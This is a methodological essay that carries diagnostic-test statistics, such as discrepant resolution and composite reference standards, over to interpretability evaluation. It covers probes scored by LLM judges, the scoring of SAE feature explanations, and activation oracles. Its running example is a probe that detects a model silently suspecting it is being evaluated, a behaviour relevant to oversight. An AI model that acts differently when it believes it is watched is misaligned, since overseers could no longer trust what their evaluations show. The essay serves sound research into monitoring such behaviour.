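Discrepant resolution requires only ten retests here. But this study also had PCR results for the 294 samples that were negative on both tests, and PCR was positive for two of them. Alonzo and Pepe therefore tried a different rule, called a composite reference standard, which counted a patient as infected if either culture or PCR was positive, whatever the immunoassay showed. Sensitivity was then 24 out of 29, or 82.8%, which is lower than the original figure. This estimate depends heavily on the samples that discrepant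 resolution never retests, since it would have been 66.7% if PCR had been positive for nine of the 294 instead of two.

### Why the revised score can't fall

Suppose the new test and the reference are both positive on *a* items, and only the reference is positive on *c* items. The resolver confirms *b*′ of the new test's extra positives and *c*′ of its apparent misses. Then:

Apparent sensitivity before revision = *a*/(*a* + *c*)

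Apparent sensitivity after revision = (*a* + *b*′)/(*a* + *b*′ + *c*′)

Since *b*′ can't be negative and *c*′ can't exceed *c*, the second value is never lower than the first. The same argument applies to specificity. Each changed label turns a disagreement into an agreement, and no agreement can become a disagreement because nobody retests those items. The resolver doesn't have to be accurate for this to happen. The FDA notes in its 2007 guidance that resolving disagreements by flipping a coin would also improve the apparent agreement.

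A numerical appendix to the guidance shows how misleading the improvement can be. It compares the new test with a fallible one on the same 220 patients, whose true status is known. The two tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. The new test was right on eight of the nine disagreements, according to a reference standard. If researchers change the fallible test's labels for those eight patients, agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. Settling the nine disagreements by coin toss would also have raised agreement, to 98.0% on average.

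The FDA calls this revision procedure "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of a biased reference. The new test's true accuracy is 96.4%, so the original figure was closer than the revised one. The revised table would also put the test's sensitivity at 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, when the true value is 86.3%. It counts seven errors that the two tests share as correct results: both miss the same six infected patients and wrongly flag the same healthy patient.

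The nine retests show that the new test is more accurate than the other test, but they exaggerate its advantage. On the disagreements, the new test makes one error and the other makes eight. Over all 220 patients, the totals are eight and 15.

### When revision brings the score closer to the truth

According to Alonzo and Pepe, Hadgu published the first objections to discrepant resolution in 1996. The main objection was that accuracy has no clear meaning if the standard for measuring it depends on the new test's own results. Hadgu and Miller showed that the revised sensitivity and specificity are too high even when the resolver is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, likewise found that the bias was usually upward.

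Defenders of the procedure could reply that unrevised labels are biased too. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green and colleagues, 1998) compared the two biases under conditions typical of DNA-based chlamydia tests. The bias in specificity after discrepant resolution was small, and generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. For sensitivity, which bias was larger depended on the conditions. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) explains that errors in the reference usually make a good test look worse than it is, so a procedure that only raises scores may bring them closer to the truth or may overshoot.

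Without revision, the new test loses credit for a correct answer when only the reference is wrong and gains credit for an incorrect one when both are wrong, so the two kinds of error partly cancel. If the resolver is perfect, discrepant resolution fixes all the errors that the reference makes alone and none of the shared ones. The revised accuracy is then the true accuracy plus the share of items on which both are wrong. Revision therefore brings the accuracy estimate closer to the truth only if the new test shares fewer than a third of the reference's errors. In the FDA's example it shares seven of 15, so revision makes the estimate less accurate.

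This rule favours Green and colleagues if the new test makes few of the same mistakes as culture, as a much more sensitive test might. But researchers can count the shared errors only by checking items on which the tests agree, and they would then no longer need discrepant resolution.

An imperfect resolver adds another risk, and Alonzo and Pepe were especially concerned about resolvers that make the same kinds of errors as the new test. The CDC describes chlamydia studies in which the resolver was a variant of the commercial test, from the same manufacturer and with the same amplification method but a different DNA target. These studies reported specificities above 99.0% to 99.5%. Studies that used an unrelated resolver, or culture without revision, reported 94.1% to 99.5%. Some of the difference may come from correctly labelling infections that culture missed, but a closely related resolver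 could also repeat the commercial test's false positives.

### Reviewing only the disagreements between a probe and a judge

It is natural for interpretability researchers to score a probe against a judge, read the transcripts on which the two disagree, find that the judge was often wrong, and report the probe's accuracy on the corrected labels. That accuracy can be wrong even if every correction is right.

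In the example with 1,000 transcripts, the subject model suspects a test in 100. The judge's sensitivity is 0.85, the probe's is 0.90, and both have a specificity of 0.95. Suppose a reviewer who never makes mistakes reads every transcript on which they disagree. The results depend on how far the probe's errors overlap with the judge's:

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.3 | Greatest overlap |
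|---|---|---|---|
| **Transcripts reviewed** | 108 | 75 | 5 |
| **Transcripts on which both are wrong** | 4 | 20 | 55 |
| **Apparent accuracy before review** | 89.3% | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| **Apparent accuracy after review** | 94.9% | 96.5% | 100% |
| **True accuracy** | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| **Apparent sensitivity before review** | 60.6% | 72.9% | 100% |
| **Apparent sensitivity after review** | 91.6% | 95.2% | 100% |
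| **True sensitivity** | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When the errors are independent, the review brings the apparent sensitivity from 60.6% to within two points of the true value, mainly by removing the judge's false positives. Green and colleagues had this kind of case in mind.

At a correlation of 0.3, the probe shares almost exactly a third of the judge's errors, and the apparent accuracy is about two points too low before the review and two points too high after it. Many of the measured error correlations between language models are near or above 0.3. If a probe's errors were as correlated with a judge's, reviewing their disagreements could easily make the accuracy estimate worse. The sensitivity estimate would still improve at a correlation of 0.3, because the judge's false positives had lowered it so much.

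When the overlap is greatest, the reviewer reads five transcripts and agrees with the probe on all of them. The researchers would then report that the probe is perfect, although it is wrong on 55 transcripts. Reviewing fewer disagreements can reveal less about shared errors.

The size of the improvement is also a poor measure of the quality of the review. With independent errors, a perfect reviewer raises the apparent accuracy from 89.3% to 94.9%. If the researchers settled each disagreement by flipping a coin instead, it would rise to 94.6% on average. A second language model could produce a similar improvement without being any more accurate than the first.

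The disagreements are still worth reading, as long as researchers report the findings separately and leave the original labels unchanged. They could report that the judge and the probe agreed on about 89% of transcripts, and that the reviewer found the probe right on 56 of the disagreements and the judge right on 51. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (October 2026) does this for a medical test. A third test matched the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers did not use it to relabel any result. They note that the third test has its own design and sensitivity and can't establish which result was correct. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) also reports its disagreements without using them to recalculate performance.

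Discrepant resolution is still used, even though *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, says that experts typically advise against it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, from October 2026, reports that agreement on positive results "improved" to 95.3% after further testing of the samples on which two methods disagreed. Some of the labels for those samples may well have been wrong, but the figure could only have gone up or stayed the same.

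### Showing the judge the method's output

The method under test can also influence the reference labels directly, for example if researchers show the judge the probe's score along with the transcript, perhaps to draw its attention to subtle cases. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a checklist for readers of medical studies, asks whether the people who determined each patient's true status were blinded to the result of the new test. The same question applies to a language model that labels transcripts.

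Suppose the probe's and judge's errors would otherwise be independent, but seeing the probe's output makes the judge switch to the probe's label on a random quarter of their disagreements. The probe's apparent accuracy rises from 89.3% to 91.9%, and its apparent sensitivity from 60.6% to 70.7%, even though the probe has not changed. The judge is right on only about one more transcript in 1,000 on average.

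The judge could also use the probe's score sensibly and produce much better labels, which might be the best available for monitoring a model. But they would be unsuitable for evaluating the probe, because some of their agreement with it would exist only because the judge had relied on its score.

Hiding the output is harder when the method is an activation oracle that answers in free text, because a judge has to read an answer to grade it. Researchers can have the judge decide on the right answer before it sees the oracle's, then grade the oracle against that. If the answer is a secret word that researchers planted, they can give the judge the word. If the judge has to work out the answer itself, blinding prevents the oracle from influencing it but doesn't make it more knowledgeable.

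The probe's results can also influence the labels through the judge's instructions. If researchers read the transcripts on which the judge and probe disagree, rewrite the instructions so that the two agree more often, and then relabel every transcript, the probe has helped define the target condition, even if the judge never sees a probe score. The FDA recommends that medical researchers who have to construct a reference standard, for example by asking a panel of experts to set criteria, do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before collecting any samples. The equivalent in interpretability is to write the judge's instructions, test them on separate transcripts and freeze them before running the probe.

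### Choosing a layer on the labels that will score it

Influence can also run from the labels to the method. Researchers often train a probe on each of many layers of the subject model and report the layer that scores best. Because they use the same labels to choose the layer and to evaluate it, the score is again too high. This isn't strictly incorporation bias, because the labels stay the same.

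Suppose probes on 20 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and researchers score them on 200 correctly labelled transcripts. Chance typically moves each score by nearly three points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average. Neighbouring layers tend to represent similar information, so the real inflation would probably be smaller, though not zero. Choosing a threshold, or the wording of an oracle's question, on the items later used for the final score inflates that score in the same way.

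Scoring the chosen probe on new transcripts removes this inflation. But if a fallible judge also labels the new transcripts, its labels still favour layers that reproduce its errors. If one layer produced a perfect probe and another produced a flawed probe that shares the judge's errors, researchers could choose the wrong layer no matter how many transcripts the judge labelled. They would need some trusted labels to choose correctly.

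*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* chose the layer using a judge's labels but scored the probes on the § symbol, so choosing the layer could not inflate the scores by fitting chance patterns. The FDA recommends testing the final version of a medical device according to its final instructions. For a probe, the equivalent is fixing the layer, direction and threshold before scoring.

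### Agreement terms and unclear results

Even when the method has not influenced the labels, researchers who score it against a fallible judge should use the FDA's terms, positive and negative percent agreement. They should report both with confidence intervals, publish the full two-by-two table and describe how they obtained the labels. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) also describes these terms as preferable when there is no reference standard or using one is impractical.

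Positive percent agreement is the share of the reference's positives that are also positive on the new test. Swapping the two tests changes the denominator, so it can change the result. In the FDA's example, both tests are positive in 40 cases. Dividing by the other test's 44 positives gives 90.9%, while dividing by the new test's 45 gives 88.9%.

High overall agreement can hide a serious weakness in a test. In one example from the guidance, two tests agree for 96.5% of 572 patients, but the new test is positive for only 67.8% of the patients the other test flags. Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. When the FDA quadruples the number of healthy patients in its 220-patient example without changing either test, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%.

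A paper about the probe in the worked example should therefore report a positive percent agreement of 60.6% with a named judge, on transcripts from a named source. It would be false to say that the probe "detects 60.6% of suspicions", because it detects 90%. Reporting the number as agreement doesn't correct it, but makes clear what it measures, so readers are less likely to assume that it will hold for another judge or mix of transcripts.

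The FDA also tells researchers not to discard a new test's equivocal results, which are like an oracle's vague answers, because the test would then help select the items on which it is scored. One alternative is to calculate the scores twice, counting the equivocal results first as positive and then as negative. *Comparison of measles IgG enzyme immunoassays (EIA) versus plaque reduction neutralization test*, a 2023 review of blood tests for measles immunity, includes six studies in which between 2% and 30% of results were equivocal. Counting them as positive raised sensitivity by up to 35.3 percentage points, and counting them as negative raised specificity by up to 36.5 points.

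A probe can produce equivocal results if researchers give it two thresholds and leave the scores between them undecided. Suppose that, of 130 transcripts the judge labels positive, the probe flags 70, clears 40 and leaves 20 undecided. Its positive percent agreement is 63.6% if researchers drop the undecided transcripts, 69.2% if they count them as positive and 53.8% if they count them as negative. Researchers should report the last two figures and the number of undecided transcripts.

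### Which rules carry over unchanged

Most of these rules apply to a probe as they do to a swab test. Researchers can keep the method's output away from the judge, freeze the method and the instructions before scoring, and leave the labels unchanged after seeing where the method and judge disagree. They can also report unclear results and describe agreement only as agreement. None of this requires a statistical model, because the rules govern what researchers do, in what order, and what they call the result. The rules hold whatever the judge's error rates are and however much its errors overlap with the probe's, whereas Staquet's correction is sensitive to both.

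The rules can't make a fallible judge accurate, though. The FDA says that to estimate a probe's true sensitivity, researchers must use a reference standard to check at least some of the cases where the probe and the judge agree, for instance by adding a random sample of these cases to the disagreements they check. They must then adjust the estimates for the share of each group that they checked.

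For a probe and a judge with an error correlation of 0.3, only 20 of about 925 agreements are shared errors, and most of those are transcripts that both wrongly flag. Both flag about 95 transcripts, and about 15 of those flags are wrong. Neither flags the other 830, of which only about five contain a suspicion that both missed. A reviewer who checked 50 random transcripts from the first group would expect to find eight errors, but would have to read about 176 from the second group, on average, to find one.

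The rule about checking agreements applies here only where a reference standard exists, such as a planted fact. For an unwritten suspicion, a reviewer who has only the transcript can't label it any more reliably than the judge can. The FDA warns that a resolver that is not a reference standard provides little or no usable information about a new test's performance. That would still be true if the reviewer checked the agreements as well as the disagreements.

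## Explanation scores when the activations are known but the scorer is fallible

When researchers score a written explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature, the reference labels are the recorded activations, which, unlike the labels in the usual case, are correct. Errors can instead come from the language model that predicts those activations from the explanation.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

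All three standard scores start with a language model, the explainer, which writes an explanation of a feature from passages where the feature is active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. One feature was active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as words for movement or change that often indicate a return. Another model, the scorer, then receives the explanation and some new passages, but not the feature's activations on them.

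Simulation is the oldest of the three. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used it on individual neurons of GPT-2, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. The scorer predicts how strongly the neuron or feature responds to each token. If *a* is the recorded activation at a token and *p* the prediction, the score is the correlation over all tokens in all passages:

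*r* = Σ(*a* − mean *a*)(*p* − mean *p*) / √[Σ(*a* − mean *a*)² × Σ(*p* − mean *p*)²]

Doubling every prediction leaves *r* unchanged, so the scorer has to get the pattern right but not the scale. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that explanations can score well even when they are too broad. For example, if a feature responds to the word "stop" only in some contexts, a scorer that predicts activity at every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

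In detection, the scorer predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, and in fuzzing it predicts whether the tokens researchers have marked fit the explanation. An explanation that gives the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues suggest using both. Researchers usually report AUROC or balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + *J*)/2, where *J* is Youden's J. Guessing gives *J* = 0, and therefore a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

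### What a low score can mean

A detection or fuzzing score combines the quality of the explanation with the skill of the scorer. Suppose that a perfect reader who applied the explanation would predict the feature's activity with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*. The scorer isn't perfect. It accepts a share *S* of the passages that fit the explanation and rejects a share *C* of those that don't. If its mistakes depend only on whether a passage fits the explanation, then:

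Share of active passages accepted = *sS* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *C*)

Share of inactive passages accepted = (1 − *c*)*S* + *c*(1 − *C*)

Measured *J* = first share − second share = (*s* + *c* − 1)(*S* + *C* − 1)

The measured J is the explanation's J multiplied by the scorer's J. If the explanation's J is 0.8 and the scorer's is 0.75, the measured J is 0.6, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.8. A worse explanation, with a J of 0.6, would get the same result from a perfect scorer.

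A low score may also be due to the feature itself, because some features have no simple description in terms of the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the subject model write words associated with reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next. Those contexts are hard to summarise, and the feature's detection score was only 0.6. A low score for a feature like this is correct, but it doesn't mean a better explainer would have helped.

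Staquet's correction does not help here because it removes the effect of errors in the reference labels, and these labels have none. With a reference sensitivity and specificity of 1, the formula returns the measured score unchanged. Researchers could instead have careful readers label which passages fit the explanation, use those labels to measure the scorer's own J, and divide the explanation's measured J by the result. But a scorer will apply an explanation such as "units of measurement" more reliably than a vague one, so its J would have to be measured for each kind of explanation. The division also fails if the scorer can get the right answer without using the explanation.

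Even the recorded activations are correct only if researchers run the subject model the same way each time. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed one set of activations with and without the special token that marks the start of a text. The typical correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with the token and 0.08 without it.

### A rule that only counts marks

Chen mainly asked how well a rule could do on these tasks if it ignored both the explanation and the words of the passage. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, had stored 1,001 fuzzing runs by language-model scorers for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. A run typically has 20 active passages and five inactive ones.

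To build an active passage, the software takes 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation and marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak. An inactive passage has no activations to mark, so the software marks random tokens instead. The number it marks in each inactive passage is the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens that fall below the 30% cut-off and are left unmarked in active passages, so inactive passages have more marks on average (3.6) than active ones (1.9).

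Chen's rule is to answer "yes" unless a passage has exactly as many marks as the software gives inactive passages. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers, which read the explanations. In one run, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so counting marks got all 25 answers right.

This comparison is a little unfair, because Chen gives the rule the number of marks that inactive passages have. A second rule, which doesn't need that number, answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. It scored 0.905. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, and so froze it and preregistered a test on 500 new features from the same autoencoder, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.837 against 0.794, but with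 so few runs the true difference could favor either the rule or the language models.

Other public datasets contain similar cues:

| Task | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuzzing, Neuronpedia** | Count the marks, knowing the number for inactive passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| **Fuzzing, 500 new features** | Compare with the most heavily marked passage | 0.902 | 0.844 |
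| **Simulation, Neuronpedia** | Predict activity only at the middle token | 0.720 | 0.478 |
| **Simulation, OpenAI's neurons** | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and the simulation scores are correlations. The third rule works because Neuronpedia centres its passages on the peak, and the fourth works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. In the current version of delphi, a widely used scoring program, every inactive passage has a mark at the same position. Only 4% of active passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks only that position reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

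Neuronpedia had not stored the marks themselves, so Chen rebuilt them. The reconstruction is probably right, because a version of the scoring software produced the same marks on every item and reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs that Chen checked.

### Did the scorers use the cues?

A language model could have reached 0.838 by using the explanation, even though a rule that ignores the explanation does better. Chen looked at active passages for which the cues point to the wrong answer. Having the number of marks typical of inactive passages didn't make either of the two main scorers accept a passage less often, so there is no sign that they counted marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 4 points, which could be chance. Passages with an off-centre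 peak may also be harder to judge, so the 24-point difference doesn't prove that Gemini used the position cue.

Removing the cues is a more direct test. Chen shows that a rule based only on the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most (1 + *D*)/2, where *D* is the total variation distance between the marks on active and inactive passages. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups in how often any set of mark patterns occurs. A perfect score is possible when *D* is 1, for example if every active passage has one mark and every inactive passage has two, but no such rule can beat guessing when the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, because *D* is then 0.

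Chen therefore gave each inactive passage the marks of an active one and ran Llama again. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, but Llama's changed by only 0.001, so Llama evidently hadn't been relying on those marks. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, did slightly better without the cues, but the software couldn't parse a quarter of its responses.

The cues may also have left the ranking of features intact. For 49 features, Chen compared scores on Neuronpedia's centred passages with scores on "natural windows", which are 64-token passages cut so that the peak can fall anywhere. The rank correlation was 0.73. The centred scores correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with how well the middle-token rule did on each feature. By Chen's preregistered criteria, these results did not show that the cue distorts rankings, but the test may have been too weak to detect a distortion. It never flagged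 one when Chen deliberately planted a position cue, although the planted cue hardly changed the ranking, so there was little distortion to detect.

The mark cues could also affect comparisons between autoencoders. Paulo and colleagues had reported fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a larger autoencoder and 0.73 for a smaller one on the same model. Removing the cues changed the gap between the two in Llama's scores by only 0.004. But Llama's scores did not reproduce the original gap even with the cues present, so this result does not support the published ordering either.

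### When a score is evidence about the explanation

Chen proposes that a score is evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats a baseline, *G*, when given the real explanation and does not beat it when given another feature's explanation. *G* is the best score that any rule from a list fixed in advance can achieve on the same items without the explanation.

The second condition is a shuffled control. On the natural windows, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation with the recorded activations was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule that always guesses the same position scored 0.015, so Jev met both conditions. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it also used the explanations, but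 far less effectively.

A simulation score also mixes two abilities, finding the right passages and finding the right tokens within them. On OpenAI's neurons, a predictor that knew each passage's average activation and nothing about its tokens would score 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. On the natural windows, such a predictor would score 0.166. Jev scored higher, at 0.331, but the difference was not statistically significant after Chen corrected for the number of tests. A good explanation should identify the right passages, so it deserves credit for doing so, but Chen recommends separately reporting the part of the score that comes from within passages, which for Jev was 0.285 of the 0.331.

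The criterion tests the items as much as the scorer. Llama 3.1 70B scores the same on Neuronpedia's original items and on the items with matched marks, but it fails the first condition on the original items, where counting marks reaches 0.969, and passes it on the matched ones, where counting is useless. Failing means that the score can't be trusted on those items, and the remedy may be to rebuild the items instead of replacing the scorer. Passing is only as convincing as the list of rules, since the items could contain a cue that nobody has thought of. The shuffled control is less exposed to this problem, because a cue in the items would still be there after the explanations were swapped, and a scorer that relied on it would keep its high score.

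### Good explanations of uninteresting features

Even when an explanation is true and the scorer reads it properly, the feature may reveal nothing that the subject model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with copies that had learned nothing, because their weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The fuzzing scores for features of the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, while smaller models showed a clearer gap.

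In another control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each input token with fresh random noise. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests the scorer was not relying on cues in the marks, which would probably have survived the change and kept the scores up.

Random networks probably score well because their features are simple. Even without training, a network turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond to one word. "The word *return*" would then be a correct explanation and should score highly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as we would expect if features there are more abstract, but in random models it did not. They recommend reporting scores for a randomised model alongside those for the trained one, which would show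 how much of a score requires no learning.

Explanation scores also only weakly predict how well features can steer a model's output. Wang and colleagues compared the two across their 90 autoencoders and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30, which means that the autoencoder with the higher explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation disappeared when they selected the features that were most effective for steering.

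An explanation can also be accurate only for the kind of text on which researchers scored it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this without asking a scorer to predict anything. If an explanation says that a feature represents a certain meaning, the feature should be active for any sentence with that meaning, in any language. Karne took features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then checked their recorded activations on other versions of the sentence. The features missed Serbian translations up to four times as often as English rewordings. They also missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script. A detection score based on English passages would not reveal this. The comparison somewhat favours English rewordings because the features had to be active for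 the English original, but this can't explain the difference between the two scripts.

### How much the settings matter

Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and varied four other choices: the body of text, the random draw of example passages, the explainer, and the wording of the explanation. For every score and both subject models, these four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder did. In simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

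Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But a new random draw from the same text shouldn't change which features look interpretable, and neither should rewording an explanation without changing its meaning. The researchers measured this with the same consistency index they used to compare explainers, where 1 is perfect. Across random draws, detection scored only 0.18 and 0.07 for the two subject models. Across rewordings, detection scored 0.82 and 0.93 but fuzzing only 0.24 and 0.27, so fuzzing seems to depend heavily on how an explanation is phrased.

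Averages over many features were much steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. A difference of 0.03 between two autoencoders' averages is therefore no larger than the effect of changing the text. The instability of individual scores matters most when researchers use them to choose features, for example to monitor or steer a model. The ten features with the highest detection scores in one random draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict.

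Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and treating the results with caution if the consistency index is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't detect the cues that Chen found. If inactive passages have extra marks in every run, the marks raise the score every time, so the results look stable.

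### Scoring features without an explanation

Leaving out the explanation can simplify the evaluation. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, show an evaluator five passages, four of which activate a feature, and ask which is the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the evaluator can find the odd one out, the feature has a recognisable pattern, even if no one can put it into words.

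The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 features and were right 64% of the time on average, or 78% for passages with the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task and tended to do better on the same features as the researchers (the rank correlation was 0.83), but it was less accurate than they were on most features. A person would understand at least some of the features that a language model fails to recognise, so a low score can reflect a weak scorer.

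Intruder detection doesn't measure whether an explanation is good, but it can help explain a low detection score. If an evaluator easily finds the intruders for a feature, the problem must be the explanation or the way the scorer applies it. If the evaluator can't find them, a better explanation probably wouldn't help much. Intruder accuracy and explanation scores measure partly different things. An earlier version of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that people's accuracy at finding intruders correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores.

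In this method, active passages have highlights on the tokens that activate the feature, while the intruder has highlights on random tokens. An evaluator might therefore pick the intruder just because its highlighted words look arbitrary. Researchers could apply Chen's approach here too, by measuring how often a rule that uses only the positions of the highlights picks the intruder.

### What agreement between two scorers can show

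Researchers can also check a scorer against a second one. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. To test the first part, a language model writes sentences that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't, and the researchers check them against the recorded activations. The other parts need a judge. For one score, the researchers amplify the feature, record which tokens become more likely, and have the judge decide which tokens match the explanation of the feature's effect. For another, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the agent has explained the link between what activates the feature and what it does.

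DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the explanations and also judged them, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the explanations for the same 250 features again. The two models' pass-or-fail judgments matched in 87.1% of cases for the first score and 80.4% for the second.

This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on DeepSeek's preference for its own writing. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same evidence and scoring rules, so any flaw in those would affect both models. Both models could also make the same mistakes, such as accepting any link that sounds plausible. Chance also inflates the agreement percentages when most explanations pass. If two judges each passed 80% of explanations independently, they would still agree 68% of the time.

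The researchers also compared DeepSeek's ratings of the link with those of two people experienced in interpreting features, who saw neither the model's scores nor each other's. On 40 features, DeepSeek agreed with one person on 95.0% of pass decisions and with the other on 92.5%. This supports using DeepSeek in place of a human reader, but it doesn't establish that the explanations are true, because the people rated whether an explanation was plausible given the evidence.

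### Models that read activations

As with feature explanations, the descriptions written by activation oracles and similar models might score just as high without the thing the score is supposed to measure. An oracle might work out from the activations what text the subject model was processing, then answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls such models verbalizers and defines privileged information as what we can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

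In the first test, two verbalizers answered questions from earlier evaluations, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B given only the text, without any activations, answered 64% correctly on average. The better verbalizer, also built from Llama, averaged 64% as well, and the other averaged 38%. A high score on these questions therefore isn't evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the input.

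The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. When Llama answered the questions using these reconstructions, its average accuracy was again about 64%. This shows that the activations contain enough of the text for verbalizers to recover it internally, though it doesn't prove that they do.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained the subject model, but not the verbalizers, on biographies of invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on. When the invented facts fitted stereotypes, so that a person's name suggested a country, the better verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time. Its answers then matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the subject model had been trained on. With entirely made-up names and attributes,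 both verbalizers scored zero on every question.

Those zeros could also mean that the activations didn't carry the facts in a usable form. In a larger version of the experiment, with at most ten possible answers per question, even a probe trained to extract the facts was right only 18% to 38% of the time. In the reverse test, which is harder to explain away, the researchers taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer and gave it activations from a subject model that had never learned them. The verbalizer still gave the made-up answer to between 12% and 45% of questions, depending on the topic. Lucky guesses may account for some of these answers, but none could have come from the subject model's knowledge of the facts.

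Li and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters, and neither of their verbalizers was one of Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles. The secret-word tests for those oracles already include a suitable control, since an oracle without the activations could only guess. Tests of whether a model suspects it is being evaluated need more care, because the prompt alone often reveals the answer. Researchers could give the prompt to a copy of the oracle's base model and ask whether the subject model would suspect a test. If the base model answered as accurately as the oracle, the oracle's score would not show that it had read a suspicion from the activations.

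Li and colleagues suggest a further test, using inputs to which the subject model and the verbalizer would respond differently. If the verbalizer switches from its own answer to the subject model's when given the activations, the information probably came from the activations.

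## Several fallible judges and no trusted labels

Researchers who don't trust a single judge often add others. They can merge the judges' answers into one label, or try to estimate each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without any trusted labels. Estimating error rates this way works if the judges' errors are independent. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the estimates can be badly wrong, and researchers may not be able to tell from the judges' answers.

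### Merging several answers into one label

Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, like the judge in the worked example, and label the same 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a suspicion. The quality of the merged label depends on the rule for merging:

| Rule for a positive label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
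| **One judge alone** | 85.0% | 95.0% | 65.4% |
| **Any of three, independent errors** | 99.7% | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| **All three, independent errors** | 61.4% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| **Majority, independent errors** | 93.9% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| **Majority, error correlation of 0.39** | 87.4% | 96.1% | 71.6% |

The last column is also the apparent sensitivity of a perfect probe scored against the merged label. With the "any" rule, that probe would look worse than it does when scored against one judge.

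The "any" rule produces a composite reference standard like the one Alonzo and Pepe used. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) analysed such standards in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, also using chlamydia testing as their example. Each added test raises the composite's sensitivity and lowers its specificity, unless every test has perfect specificity. They conclude that such a composite may be no better than a single imperfect test, and that it can overstate a new test's accuracy if the two share errors. Requiring all three judges to agree has the opposite weakness, because it limits positive labels to cases that every judge can spot.

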